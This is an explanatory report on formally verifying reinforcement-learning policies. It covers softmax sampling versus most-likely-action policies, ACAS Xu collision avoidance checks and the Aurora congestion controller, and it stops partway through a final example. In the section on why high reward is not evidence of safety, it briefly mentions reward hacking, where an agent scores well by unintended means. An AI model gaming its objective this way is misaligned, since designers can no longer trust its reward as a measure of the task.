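# Verifying Trained Reinforcement Learning Policies, Deterministic and Stochastic

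## What it means to verify a trained policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. At each step, the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. Engineers have used the method to control robots and to play Go, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) lists autonomous driving and medical treatment planning among the method's uses.

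Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. The rule is usually a neural network, and inspecting the network's internal numbers does not reveal how the agent will behave. Verifying the policy means freezing the trained network and establishing whether it satisfies a property, a precise statement such as "the collision probability within 100 steps is below 1%". Landers and Doryab use the word "verification" only for methods that either guarantee a property over an infinite set of inputs or find a counterexample, a concrete input or run that violates it. Many methods used in practice are less strict and produce a probability or an estimate instead, partly because both the environment and the policy can be random.

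### One network, two policies

A policy network takes in the observation as a list of numbers, say the distances and speeds of nearby vehicles, and passes it through several layers. When the agent has a fixed menu of actions, the network works like a classifier, as OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of the company's introduction to the subject, puts it. The last layer produces one number per action, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

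π(a|s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

Here s is the observed state, z_a is the logit of action a, and the sum runs over all available actions. Only the differences between logits matter. Adding 1,000 to every one of them changes nothing, as the lecture slides *Gradient-Bandit Algorithms* (2023) point out. With two actions, a gap of 4.6 between the logits gives probabilities of about 0.99 and 0.01. And because an exponential is never zero, the softmax never gives any action a probability of exactly zero, however bad the action. (For actions on a continuous scale, such as a steering angle, the network usually outputs the centre of a bell curve, and the agent draws from that.)

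A program can run such a network in two ways. It can draw each action at random according to the probabilities, which makes the policy stochastic, so the agent may act differently on two visits to the same state. Or it can always take the most probable action, which makes the policy deterministic. This most-likely-action version uses the same weights.

Switching between the deterministic and stochastic versions of a policy often means changing one argument in the code, but the advice on how to set it conflicts. *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks*, the guide to the open-source training library Stable-Baselines3, notes that policies from two common algorithms, PPO and A2C, are stochastic by default. It recommends turning sampling off because this "frequently leads to better performance". In the forum thread *Deploying a learned policy under "explore=False / True"*, a user quotes a warning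 from another library, RLlib, that the best policy may be stochastic and that the agent no longer follows it with sampling off. Both pieces of advice are about reward, and neither addresses which version is safer.

Researchers, too, sometimes switch from one version to the other. In *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) describe networks that output a probability distribution over actions, then assume that the agent always picks the most probable one. This choice is legitimate, but results for an agent that always picks the most probable action do not carry over to one that samples.

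### From a policy to a Markov chain

Whether an action is safe depends on what follows it, so most verification needs a model of the environment. The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a start state, a set of actions and, for every state s and action a, the probability T(s,a,s′) of landing in each next state s′. Labels such as "collision" mark the states that matter. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

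*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a children's board game. Players throw a die and must pick all the fruit from four trees before a raven reaches the orchard. The throw is random, and the players have a real choice only when the die shows a basket, which lets them take any fruit they like. The complete game has about 22,500 states, which is small for Storm, the probabilistic model checker that the tutorial teaches. Storm computes the probability that a property holds in a finite model.

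An MDP alone does not fix the probability of a collision, or of losing to the raven, because it leaves the choices open. A policy closes them. Suppose the policy is memoryless, meaning that it uses only the current observation, and suppose that the observation reveals the whole state. In state s the agent takes action a with probability π(a|s), and the environment then moves to s′ with probability T(s,a,s′). The probability of both events is the product of the two numbers. Since the agent takes exactly one action per step, the products for the different actions add up:

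P(s,s′) = Σ_a π(a|s) T(s,a,s′)

The result is a purely probabilistic system with no choices left, called the induced Markov chain, and every question about the policy's future behaviour in the model is a question about this chain. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) gives a small example with four positions. From position A, the action UP leads to B with probability 0.2 and to C with probability 0.8. The policy picks UP with probability 0.3 and DOWN with probability 0.7. DOWN does not lead to B, so the chain moves from A to B with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

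A deterministic policy is the special case in which π(a|s) equals 1 for a single action, written μ(s), and 0 for all others. The sum then reduces to one term, P(s,s′) = T(s,μ(s),s′). In the four-position example, the most-likely-action version of the policy always goes DOWN from A, which removes the 6% chance of stepping from A to B. If B were a collision, a safety analysis of this version would miss it.

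The construction only requires querying the policy for its action probabilities, so it does not matter how the policy computes them. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) applies it to policies from quantum reinforcement learning. The construction also works for policies with memory, but in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) the states of the induced chain are whole histories of the process, so their number grows with every step.

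A model checker can also use the MDP alone to compute the lowest and highest probability of failure that any policy could produce. A trained policy's failure probability must lie between these bounds, whether the policy is deterministic or stochastic. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) notes that memoryless deterministic policies can attain both bounds for the usual kinds of property. So when the agent sees the full state, a stochastic policy cannot have a lower failure probability than the best deterministic policy.

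### When "safe" is a yes-or-no matter

Either the policy or the environment, or both, can be random, and the meaning of "safe" shifts accordingly.

| | Deterministic environment | Random environment |
|---|---|---|
| **Deterministic policy** | One possible run from each start state; it fails or it does not. Yes or no. | Many possible runs, which differ only by the environment's luck. A probability. |
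| **Stochastic policy** | Many possible runs in a fully predictable world, which differ only by the policy's own draws. A probability. | Both sources of chance multiply together along each run. A probability. |

If nothing is random, a policy is safe on a set of start states when every state in the set leads to a harmless run. Randomness in the environment can come from weather or traffic, but Landers and Doryab also count noisy sensors and hardware faults, which can turn the intended action into another one. Choosing the start state at random also makes safety a matter of probability, even if everything after that choice is predictable.

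In the other three cases, we can still ask the yes-or-no question of whether failure has a probability above zero. The answer is useful for a deterministic policy in a random environment, since training may have steered the agent away from every state in which chance could cause a failure. It is nearly useless for a policy that samples from a softmax. Such a policy gives every action a positive probability, so the agent can reach any state that some sequence of actions could reach. Failure is then impossible only if it is impossible for every policy, including an untrained one. Unless designers block certain actions outright, the useful question about a sampled softmax policy is how likely it is to fail within a given number of steps.

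### A 1% slip, repeated

Suppose an agent in a predictable environment has two actions at every step, one harmless and one fatal. Its network assigns probability 0.99 to the harmless action and 0.01 to the fatal one in every state.

The most-likely-action version takes the harmless action each time. It never fails, over any number of steps, and the proof takes one line.

The sampled version survives each step with probability 0.99. The draws are independent, so the probability that it fails within 100 steps is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The probability of failure is just under 10% over 10 steps and more than 99.99% over 1,000 steps, and failure is certain if the number of steps is unlimited.

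The same answer comes out of the general recipe for such problems, which Landers and Doryab set out. Let F_k(s) be the probability of reaching a failure state within k steps from s. It is 1 if s is already a failure state, and 0 if s is not and no steps remain. Otherwise it is the average of F_{k−1} over the next states, weighted by their probabilities in the induced chain:

F_k(s) = Σ_s′ P(s,s′) F_{k−1}(s′)

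Here that reduces to F_k = 0.01 + 0.99 F_{k−1}, so F_k = 1 − 0.99^k. To keep the probability of failure within 100 steps below 1%, the fatal action's probability must fall to about one in ten thousand per step, which requires a logit gap of roughly 9.2 instead of 4.6.

The example is exaggerated, because few real tasks offer a fatal action at every step, action probabilities vary from state to state, and many slips are recoverable. The 63% figure therefore doesn't indicate how a typical policy will perform. The most-likely-action version is also not always safer, so neither version's failure rate bounds the other's. If an agent faces one decision and the network gives the fatal action probability 0.51, the most-likely-action version always fails, while the sampled version fails 51% of the time.

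### Why high reward is not evidence of safety

A dangerous policy can still score well in training. Training tries to maximize the expected return, the total reward averaged over all the runs that the policy could produce, and an average can hide rare events. Suppose a run earns 100 points if it ends well and none if it ends in a crash. A policy that never crashes averages 100, and one that crashes once in a thousand runs averages 99.9. Nobody could tell the two apart on a training curve. Many algorithms also discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.6% of one received now, so a failure late in a run has little effect on the quantity that training maximizes.

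A small number of separate test episodes after training can miss a policy's failures. Stable-Baselines3 suggests averaging the reward over 5 to 20 episodes, which is reasonable for tracking progress. But a policy that crashes in 5% of episodes has a 36% chance of completing 20 without a crash.

The reward may also omit an important requirement. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, cite reward hacking, in which an agent scores well by means its designers did not intend. They also describe a requirement that a reward expresses badly: an office robot must keep returning to each of two offices forever, never enter the conference room while it is busy, and visit the break room at some point. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, can express this in one line. A reward based only on the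 current state and action does not record which office the robot visited last. Gross and Spieker argue more generally that rewards are not expressive enough to encode complex safety requirements, so such requirements should be checked separately.

The reported reward may also come from a different policy than the one deployed. An algorithm such as PPO samples actions during training, so the training curve records the reward earned by the stochastic policy. If a team then deploys a deterministic version that always takes the most likely action, the curve does not measure that version's reward.

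### Single decisions and whole runs

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, July 2026) distinguishes step-wise properties, which concern a single decision, from multi-step properties, which concern a whole run.

A step-wise property has two parts: a set of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs. For example, suppose a robot with a laser range finder has an obstacle straight ahead and can go forward, left or right. The input set contains the sensor readings for that situation and every reading within a small margin of noise around them. The unsafe outputs are those in which the value for "forward" is highest. A solver either finds a reading in the input set that produces an unsafe output or shows that there is none. This check requires no model of the environment, and general-purpose tools for checking neural networks can perform it.

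A multi-step property concerns how the policy and environment interact over time, for instance that no run from any permitted start state ever reaches a collision. Marzari and colleagues stress that good single decisions do not guarantee such a property, because a policy can withstand noise at every step and still drift into danger as small errors accumulate. Landers and Doryab explain that checking t consecutive decisions of a network with n nodes is effectively like checking one network with t·n nodes, which raises the worst-case effort from the order of 2^n to 2^(t·n).

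The step-wise check in the example is enough only if the agent always takes its most likely action. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so if "forward" never has the highest logit for a set of readings, this agent never chooses it for those readings. An agent that samples could still choose "forward" with a probability just under one half. In the 0.99 example, a ranking check would correctly pass in every state, but the sampled policy would still fail within 100 steps 63% of the time. A step-wise property for a sampled policy has to limit the action's probability, for example by requiring that the probability of "forward" stays below 0.001 for every reading in the set.

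### Proofs, probabilities, bounds and estimates

The strongest verdict is a proof that a property holds for every input or every run under consideration. For the version in the example that takes the most likely action, this means proving that the harmless action always ranks first.

When outcomes depend on chance, a model checker can compute the probability of failure from the induced chain. Volk and colleagues describe two forms of answer. One is a yes or no against a threshold, such as "below 1%", and the other is the probability itself, up to a guaranteed precision, which is what "exact" means here. The method must work through the states the policy can reach, so it suits finite models of moderate size.

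For larger or continuous models, researchers often settle for a bound. They compute an over-approximation, a set or range that contains everything the system could do and perhaps some things it could not. Suppose an analysis of the sampled policy shows that its 100-step failure probability is at most 70%. This proves the property "below 75%" but leaves "below 65%" undecided, though both are true.

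A verification method is sound if it never declares an unsafe policy safe, and complete if it always reaches a definite verdict given enough time. Over-approximation is sound but not complete. Landers and Doryab give an example involving a single decision, where the property to verify is that a vehicle prefers left over right whenever an obstacle is close on its right. The analysis bounds the output for "left" between 0.25 and 1.5 and the output for "right" between 0.3 and 1.9. These ranges overlap, so the method can neither confirm nor refute the property. The usual remedy is to split the input set into smaller pieces and compute tighter ranges for each, which can take exponentially long.

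Statistical estimates come from rollouts, which are simulated or real runs of the policy. A thousand rollouts of 100 steps each would typically put the sampled policy's failure rate within about three percentage points of the true 63%. The main advantage of this method is that the number of runs needed for a given precision does not grow with the number of states. The method has a small chance of being wrong, which a careful user states in advance. It also tends to miss rare failures, and a thousand runs will almost certainly miss one that occurs once in a million. Falsification, a deliberate search for counterexamples, finds bugs more efficiently than random runs do, but Manganaris and colleagues point out that failing to find a counterexample does not guarantee that none exists.

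These verdicts hold for the model, or for the simulator that generated the runs, and may not hold for the real system. Marzari and colleagues list this as an open problem, since most methods assume that the environment's behaviour is known or closely approximated, while real systems are subject to disturbances and changing conditions.

### How researchers currently divide the field

Marzari and colleagues classify the methods mainly by paradigm (formal or probabilistic), temporal scope (step-wise or multi-step), and strength of guarantee (from sound and complete down to probabilistic). They also rate whether each tool works on trained policies without much reformulation, and they describe a newer task, enumeration, which maps all the inputs that lead to an unsafe action instead of finding just one. The step-wise methods are the mature ones, and only three entries in their overview of tools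 and papers work at the multi-step level.

In this scheme, "probabilistic" describes the guarantee, regardless of how the agent picks its actions. Whether the policy is stochastic is not one of the axes. A probabilistic method can examine a deterministic policy, for instance by estimating what share of noisy sensor readings leads to a bad decision, and a formal method can prove that a stochastic policy fails with probability below 1%.

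Other surveys classify verification methods differently, but a tool's category usually does not show whether its result applies to the sampled policy or to the version that always takes the most likely action. Manganaris and colleagues sort methods by the kind of specification they can handle, and Mazouni and colleagues separate formal verification from testing. Landers and Doryab come closest to making this distinction, with a section on stochasticity that covers unreliable environments and, more briefly, policies that sample their actions. In most cases the reader has to check the individual paper to find out how the agent chose its actions.

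## Checking single decisions in aircraft collision avoidance

Much of the work on step-wise checks developed around one example, a collision avoidance system for drones called ACAS Xu. The drone tracks a nearby aircraft, called the intruder, and once a second the system issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

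Engineers modelled aircraft encounters as an MDP and computed the scores of the ACAS Xu advisories with dynamic programming, which needs no learning (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018, *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). Even after heavy thinning, the resulting table held five scores for each of 120 million situations and took up more than 2 GB, too much for certified avionics. To compress it, Julian and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce the scores, using ordinary regression rather than trial and error, with an extra penalty for errors that could change which advisory ranks first.

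So these networks imitate a computed policy. They still belong in this report because a verifier works on the finished network, regardless of how its weights were produced.

The final design uses 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. In 10 million simulated encounters, about 1.45 of every 10,000 led to a near mid-air collision with the networks, compared with 1.47 with the table. But simulations test only a sample of the possible inputs, and a network could give a bad advisory on an untested one.

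### One property in full

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to close that gap for an early prototype. The prototype has 45 networks, each with five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers containing 300 ReLU nodes in total. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The prototype chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

One of their ten properties, φ3, concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching:

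| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the intruder | within 0.06 radians (about 3.4°) of straight ahead |
| Intruder's heading relative to the drone's | at least 3.10 radians, so almost exactly opposite |
| Drone's speed | at least 980 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | at least 960 feet per second |
| **Required output** | "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score |

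In other words, the network must advise some turn. The ranges describe a five-dimensional box, and the property must hold at each of its infinitely many points. The property applies to 42 of the 45 networks. The other three handle cases in which no turn is in force and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for about a minute or more.

### From a network to a list of constraints

Reluplex searches for a violation, which here is an input in the box for which "clear of conflict" scores lowest. Reluplex requires the whole problem to be written as numerical constraints.

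1. The input ranges already are linear inequalities, such as distance ≥ 1,500.
2. Every hidden node first computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus a constant. Call this sum b. It gives one linear equation per node.
3. The node then outputs f = max(0, b). This is the awkward part, because it is two linear rules in one: either b ≥ 0 and f = b (the node is active), or b ≤ 0 and f = 0 (it is inactive).
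4. The negated property says that the score for "clear of conflict" is no higher than any of the other four. That makes four more linear inequalities.

If some set of numbers satisfies all the constraints, its input values are a counterexample. If none does, the property holds throughout the box. (Some properties negate to an "or". To show that "strong right" always wins, one can run four queries, each asking whether a particular rival can match or beat it.)

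Without step 3 this would be a linear program, which the simplex method handles well. Fixing each ReLU as active or inactive also leaves a linear program, but 300 ReLUs allow 2^300 combinations, roughly 10^90. Reluplex therefore runs a version of simplex in which b and f may temporarily not match, repairs the mismatches as it goes, and splits a node into its two cases only when repeated repairs fail. It also tightens the range of each b, and a node whose range lies entirely above or below zero needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs settled the rest.

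### What Reluplex proved and refuted

| Property | Networks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| φ1: intruder distant and much slower; "clear" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 |
| φ2: same situation; "clear" is never the worst-scored advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
| φ3: intruder ahead and approaching; "clear" never wins | 42 | Proved for all |
| φ4: intruder ahead, moving away more slowly than the drone; "clear" never wins | 42 | Proved for all |
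| φ5, φ6, φ9, φ10: a particular advisory always wins in a given region | 1 each | Proved |
| φ7: large vertical separation; no strong turns | 1 | Timed out |
| φ8: large vertical separation after "weak left"; only "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted |

The φ3 proofs took just under eight hours in total, and the φ1 proofs more than four and a half days. These times are now of historical interest, but by 2017, earlier dedicated tools had only handled networks with 10 or 20 hidden nodes.

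A refuted property does not always mean a bad network. The 35 failures of φ2 were acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The φ8 counterexample was a real discrepancy with the table that had already appeared in simulations, and the team planned to retrain. Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic for speed and checked the accumulated rounding error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not strictly guarantee that the proofs are sound.

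### Why the worst case is hard

Some splitting is probably unavoidable. Katz and colleagues argue that a fast verifier for ReLU networks could also solve 3-SAT quickly. In 3-SAT, the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause in a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". The problem is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would give polynomial-time methods for a vast range of other problems, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

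The translation is short. Let each input be 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not c" becomes 1 − c. A clause with the three terms q1, q2 and q3 becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

which equals 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. Now add up the results for all n clauses. The network's output can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution.

Network inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which the original proof did not handle properly. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired this and another flaw, so the result stands. They also proved that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. The difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. If that number has a fixed limit, the time needed grows only polynomially with the rest of the problem's size.

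NP-hardness concerns the worst case, though, and a particular query on a particular network can still be easy.

### Bounds first, then branching

Most current tools start by over-approximating the outputs rather than searching for a bad input, and they divide the problem only where the computed range is too wide.

Take a toy agent with one input x between −1 and 1. It has a safe action with the fixed score y0 = 1.2 and an unsafe action with the score y1 = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and it takes whichever scores higher. We want to prove that y1 never exceeds 1.2. (It never does, since y1 is just the absolute value of x.)

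Interval analysis computes bounds by passing the range of x through the network one operation at a time. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(−x), so their sum lies between 0 and 2. The bound y1 ≤ 2 is correct but useless here. Landers and Doryab point out that intervals ignore dependencies. In this case, the intervals allow both terms to equal 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

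Splitting the input range at x = 0 fixes this. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is exactly 0, so y1 is at most 1. For x between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is exactly 0, so y1 is also at most 1. The two halves cover every input, and 1 is less than 1.2, which completes the proof. This method, called branch and bound, computes bounds, splits the input range where they are inconclusive, and repeats.

Bounding each ReLU by a straight line makes the split unnecessary. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels the x terms and gives y1 ≤ 1. Linear bounds like these are the core of α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. These bounds are still over-approximations, and the tool still has to branch on larger networks.

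The program can branch on the input, as above, or on a single ReLU whose input could still be positive or negative. Each branch then carries an extra condition, such as "this node's sum is at least zero". Plain bound propagation cannot use this condition because it treats nodes one by one. The β in the name is a multiplier that incorporates the condition into the bound. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), every non-negative β gives a valid bound, so the program can adjust β freely to search for the tightest one. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) explains that the method is complete because, after enough splits, the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed and the network is linear on each piece. In the worst case, there are still exponentially many pieces. The practical gain comes from graphics processors, which can bound tens of thousands of pieces at once.

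For any region, comparing the computed output range with the set of unsafe outputs has three possible results:

- **The range misses the unsafe set.** The region is safe. This would happen in the toy example without any split if y0 were 2.5.
- **The range lies wholly inside the unsafe set.** Every input in the region violates the property, as would happen if y0 were −0.1.
- **The two overlap only in part.** The result is undecided. The bounds may be too loose, as with y0 = 1.2, or the region may really contain both good and bad inputs, as with y0 = 0.5.

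One input that violates a property refutes it, so a verifier does not have to wait for the second result. With y0 = 0.5, trying x = 1 gives y1 = 1, which is a counterexample.

In benchmarks from a survey by Marzari and colleagues, many tools perform about equally well on property φ1 of ACAS Xu. Their performance differs more on networks for reinforcement learning tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart or landing a spacecraft. On these networks, tools based on bound propagation outperform exact solvers, and their advantage grows with the number of queries. Results on ACAS Xu alone are therefore a poor guide to choosing a tool for another policy.

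### Mapping every unsafe input

Enumeration shows whether a fault is an isolated point or covers half the input space. In the toy example with y0 = 0.5, cutting the input range into four equal pieces is enough to map the unsafe region. The agent takes the unsafe action everywhere in the two outer pieces, except for ties at their inner edges, and nowhere in the two inner ones. Developers can use such a map to collect more training data where the policy fails, or to switch to a backup controller there.

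The exact version of this task is #P-hard, which puts it in a class of counting problems thought to be harder than NP-complete ones. Faster methods find only part of the region. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, RF-ProVe. It runs the network on random inputs, labels each input as unsafe or not, and trains a set of decision trees on the labels. Each tree divides the input space into boxes, and the boxes that contain only unsafe samples become candidates.

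A candidate box may look uniformly unsafe only because few samples fell into it, so RF-ProVe tests it with n = ln δ / ln R fresh samples, rounded up, and keeps it only if all of them are unsafe. For R = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, n is 459. A box that is less than 99% unsafe would pass this test with a probability below 0.99^459, or just under 1%.

The survey compares four methods on VCAS, a related collision avoidance benchmark with vertical manoeuvres. Coverage is the share of the true unsafe region that the boxes capture, and error is the share of the boxes' volume that is safe.

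| Method | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact enumeration | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| PREMAP (proven bounds) | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| ε-ProVe (sampling, one decision tree) | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| RF-ProVe (sampling, many trees) | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |

RF-ProVe is about 20,000 times faster than exact enumeration, but it misses nearly a tenth of the unsafe region, so an input outside its boxes may still be unsafe. ε-ProVe was faster on the pole-balancing task, taking 2 seconds to RF-ProVe's 4.5, but slower on a harder task in which an aircraft rejoins a formation, taking 260 seconds to RF-ProVe's 66. The percentages measure volume, so they can understate the importance of a tiny region that the policy keeps steering into.

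### Correct decisions, unsafe flights

None of these checks proves that the aircraft stay apart. For example, φ3 covers two aircraft that meet head-on at 980 and 960 feet per second. They approach each other at 1,940 feet per second, so when they are 1,800 feet apart, they have less than a second before they meet. In that time, a strong turn changes the drone's heading by less than 3 degrees. Advising a turn is correct, but whether the aircraft miss each other depends on their altitudes and on what the system advised earlier.

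Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole encounters. They made assumptions that favoured the system: perfect sensors, a drone that follows each advisory instantly and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They defined a near mid-air collision as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally while at the same altitude.

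They worked backwards from all the collision states, which they divided into about 1.27 million pieces. For each piece, they computed where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. They then rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid and ran the network on each grid point to find which of these earlier states would have produced the advisory in question. They repeated this process until no earlier state remained or they reached a legitimate starting state, with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart.

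Counterexamples usually turned up in less than a minute. The original networks also led to collisions when Bak and Tran replayed the starting positions, so the counterexamples were not artefacts of the rounding. In one case, the drone was already moving clear of the intruder's straight path when the system turned it back into that path.

Some of these cases would have been hard to find with random simulation. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and were losing vertical separation, batches of 1.5 million random encounters averaged 0.07 collisions, so most batches would have contained none. Across 100 such batches, no collision involved a drone flying faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision with a drone flying at 964 feet per second.

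Bak and Tran also used the method to prove, in 32 minutes, that no collision can occur when the drone's speed is restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof only covers a version of the system that rounds its inputs in the same way. The collisions were found in an early research prototype and are not evidence about later versions of ACAS Xu.

The next case also follows a policy over many steps, but does so by chaining copies of the network together.

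### What a proof about rankings covers

All the ACAS Xu properties except φ1 compare scores with one another. This suits a deterministic policy that runs the network once and takes the best-scored action, because the ranking of the scores determines its decision.

A proof about the ranking may not cover the final decision if another step comes between them. Julian and colleagues explain that ACAS Xu allows for sensor error by scoring several possible states and averaging the results. Suppose the drone's sensors leave two equally likely states, and higher scores are better. In one, "left" scores 10, "clear" 8 and "right" 0. In the other, "left" scores 0, "clear" 8 and "right" 10. "Clear" doesn't score highest in either state, so a property like φ3 holds in both. But "clear" averages 8 and each turn averages 5, so the system advises no turn.

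Proving that an action never ranks first guarantees even less when the agent samples, because the agent can still take that action. ACAS Xu does not sample, but for a policy that did, a solver could check that there is always another action whose logit is at least 6.9 higher than that of "clear", which keeps the probability of "clear" below about one in a thousand. The negation of this property is still a set of linear inequalities, but tighter bounds on the probability require handling the softmax itself, as in the cruise control case below.

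Enumeration needs a similar change. A softmax policy can take the unsafe action at every input, so a map of the inputs where this can happen would cover the entire input space. To get a useful map, the developers first have to decide what probability of the unsafe action they will accept.

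## Checking an internet congestion controller over many steps

A computer sending data over the internet has to decide how fast to send it. Sending too fast causes queues to build up along the route and packets to be lost, while sending too slowly wastes bandwidth. The sender cannot see the link's capacity or the competing traffic, so it has to infer both from the receiver's acknowledgements. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018) used simulated links to train a small neural network, called Aurora, to choose the sending rate.

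After each short interval, Aurora records three numbers:

- **Latency gradient:** how quickly delays are rising or falling.
- **Latency ratio:** the current delay divided by the lowest delay so far.
- **Sending ratio:** packets sent divided by packets acknowledged. A value of 1 means that no packets were lost, and 2 means that half were.

In the version discussed below, the network takes the last ten of these triples (30 numbers) as input and outputs a single number, a. The sender multiplies its rate by 1 + 0.025a if a is positive and divides it by 1 + 0.025|a| if a is negative.

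A sender that slows down once on an idle link loses almost nothing, but one that keeps slowing down is useless. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) presents whiRL, a tool for checking requirements that span a sequence of decisions.

### "Never" and "eventually"

A safety property holds if something bad never happens, so a finite run can refute it. A liveness property holds if something good eventually happens. Only an infinite run can refute it, because after any finite number of steps the good event could still happen later.

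Aurora has a safety property and a liveness property for the same situation, in which delays stay near their minimum but at least half the packets are lost. This can happen on a link with a small buffer, which drops excess packets instead of queueing them. The safety property requires Aurora to always lower its rate in the next decision. The liveness property is weaker and requires only that Aurora eventually lower its rate if the situation persists.

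### Chaining copies of the network

whiRL treats every possible 30-number input as a state, and needs a rule for which states can follow which. For Aurora, the rule comes mainly from the input format. Nine of the ten triples carry over to the next state, shifted by one place, and a new measurement fills the free slot. The rule includes no model of bandwidth or queues, so the new measurement can take any value that the property under study allows. This is an over-approximation. A proof therefore also covers real links, but a counterexample may rely on measurements that no real link would produce.

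To examine k consecutive decisions, whiRL places k copies of the network side by side and gives each copy one state as its input. It adds the constraints that link each state to the next, and passes everything to Marabou, a solver that turns each copy into constraints much as Reluplex did for ACAS Xu. For a safety property, the solver looks for states x₁ to x_k that satisfy

start(x₁) ∧ step(x₁,x₂) ∧ … ∧ step(x_{k−1},x_k) ∧ (bad(x₁) ∨ … ∨ bad(x_k))

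where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". This technique is bounded model checking. For a liveness property, the last part changes: none of the k states may be good, and the final state must equal an earlier one. The states then form a loop that the system can repeat forever without anything good happening.

A counterexample is a list of network inputs with their outputs. In a loop of two states, the history in the first state alternates between two triples (x, y, x, y and so on), and the history in the second is y, x, y, x and so on. The overlap between histories makes the search easier, because five copies of the network have 150 inputs between them but only 42 can vary independently.

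Eliyahu and colleagues let Aurora start in any state, because a congestion controller must handle any network conditions, including a sudden change of route. Any bad state is therefore a possible starting state, so Aurora's safety property can be verified by checking one decision, like the ACAS Xu properties, while only the liveness properties need the chain.

### What the bounded search found

Eliyahu and colleagues checked four properties. "Excellent conditions" means no packets are lost, the latency ratio is at most 1.01 and the latency gradient is within 0.01 of zero. "Heavy loss" has the same latency limits, but every sending ratio is at least 2.

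| Property | Type | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent conditions: eventually changes its rate | Liveness | No counterexample for k up to 10 | Seconds |
| Excellent conditions: eventually raises its rate | Liveness | Refuted at k = 2 | Seconds |
| Heavy loss: lowers its rate at once | Safety | Refuted at k = 1 | Seconds |
| Heavy loss: eventually lowers its rate | Liveness | No counterexample for k up to 8; undecided at 9 and 10 | Seconds for k up to 3, hours for 7 and 8, over 24 hours for 9 and 10 |

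In the counterexample for excellent conditions, Aurora repeatedly lowers its rate until it reaches the minimum, and stays there. This failure is believable despite the crude model of the environment, because a link with spare capacity still looks excellent as the sender slows down. In the heavy-loss counterexample, the network outputs exactly 0, which leaves the rate unchanged, although the loss is high and fluctuating.

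Eliyahu and colleagues repeated the checks over seven training episodes. The two properties without counterexamples passed after the first episode, and the other two failed throughout. The researchers suspect that the reward penalises some kinds of bad behaviour heavily, so the network learns to avoid those early but never learns to avoid others.

Eliyahu and colleagues verified a modified version of Aurora. The original network used the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth activation function that Marabou did not support, so they replaced it with ReLUs and retrained the network. The retrained network earned a similar reward.

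### From k steps to all steps

A simpler controller shows why a bounded search cannot prove a liveness property. Suppose its only inputs are the last two sending ratios, a followed by b, and it outputs a − b − 0.5. All ratios lie between 2 and 4, so the controller should always slow down, and any output of zero or more is a mistake. This happens whenever the ratio has just fallen by at least 0.5, for example from 4 to 3.5.

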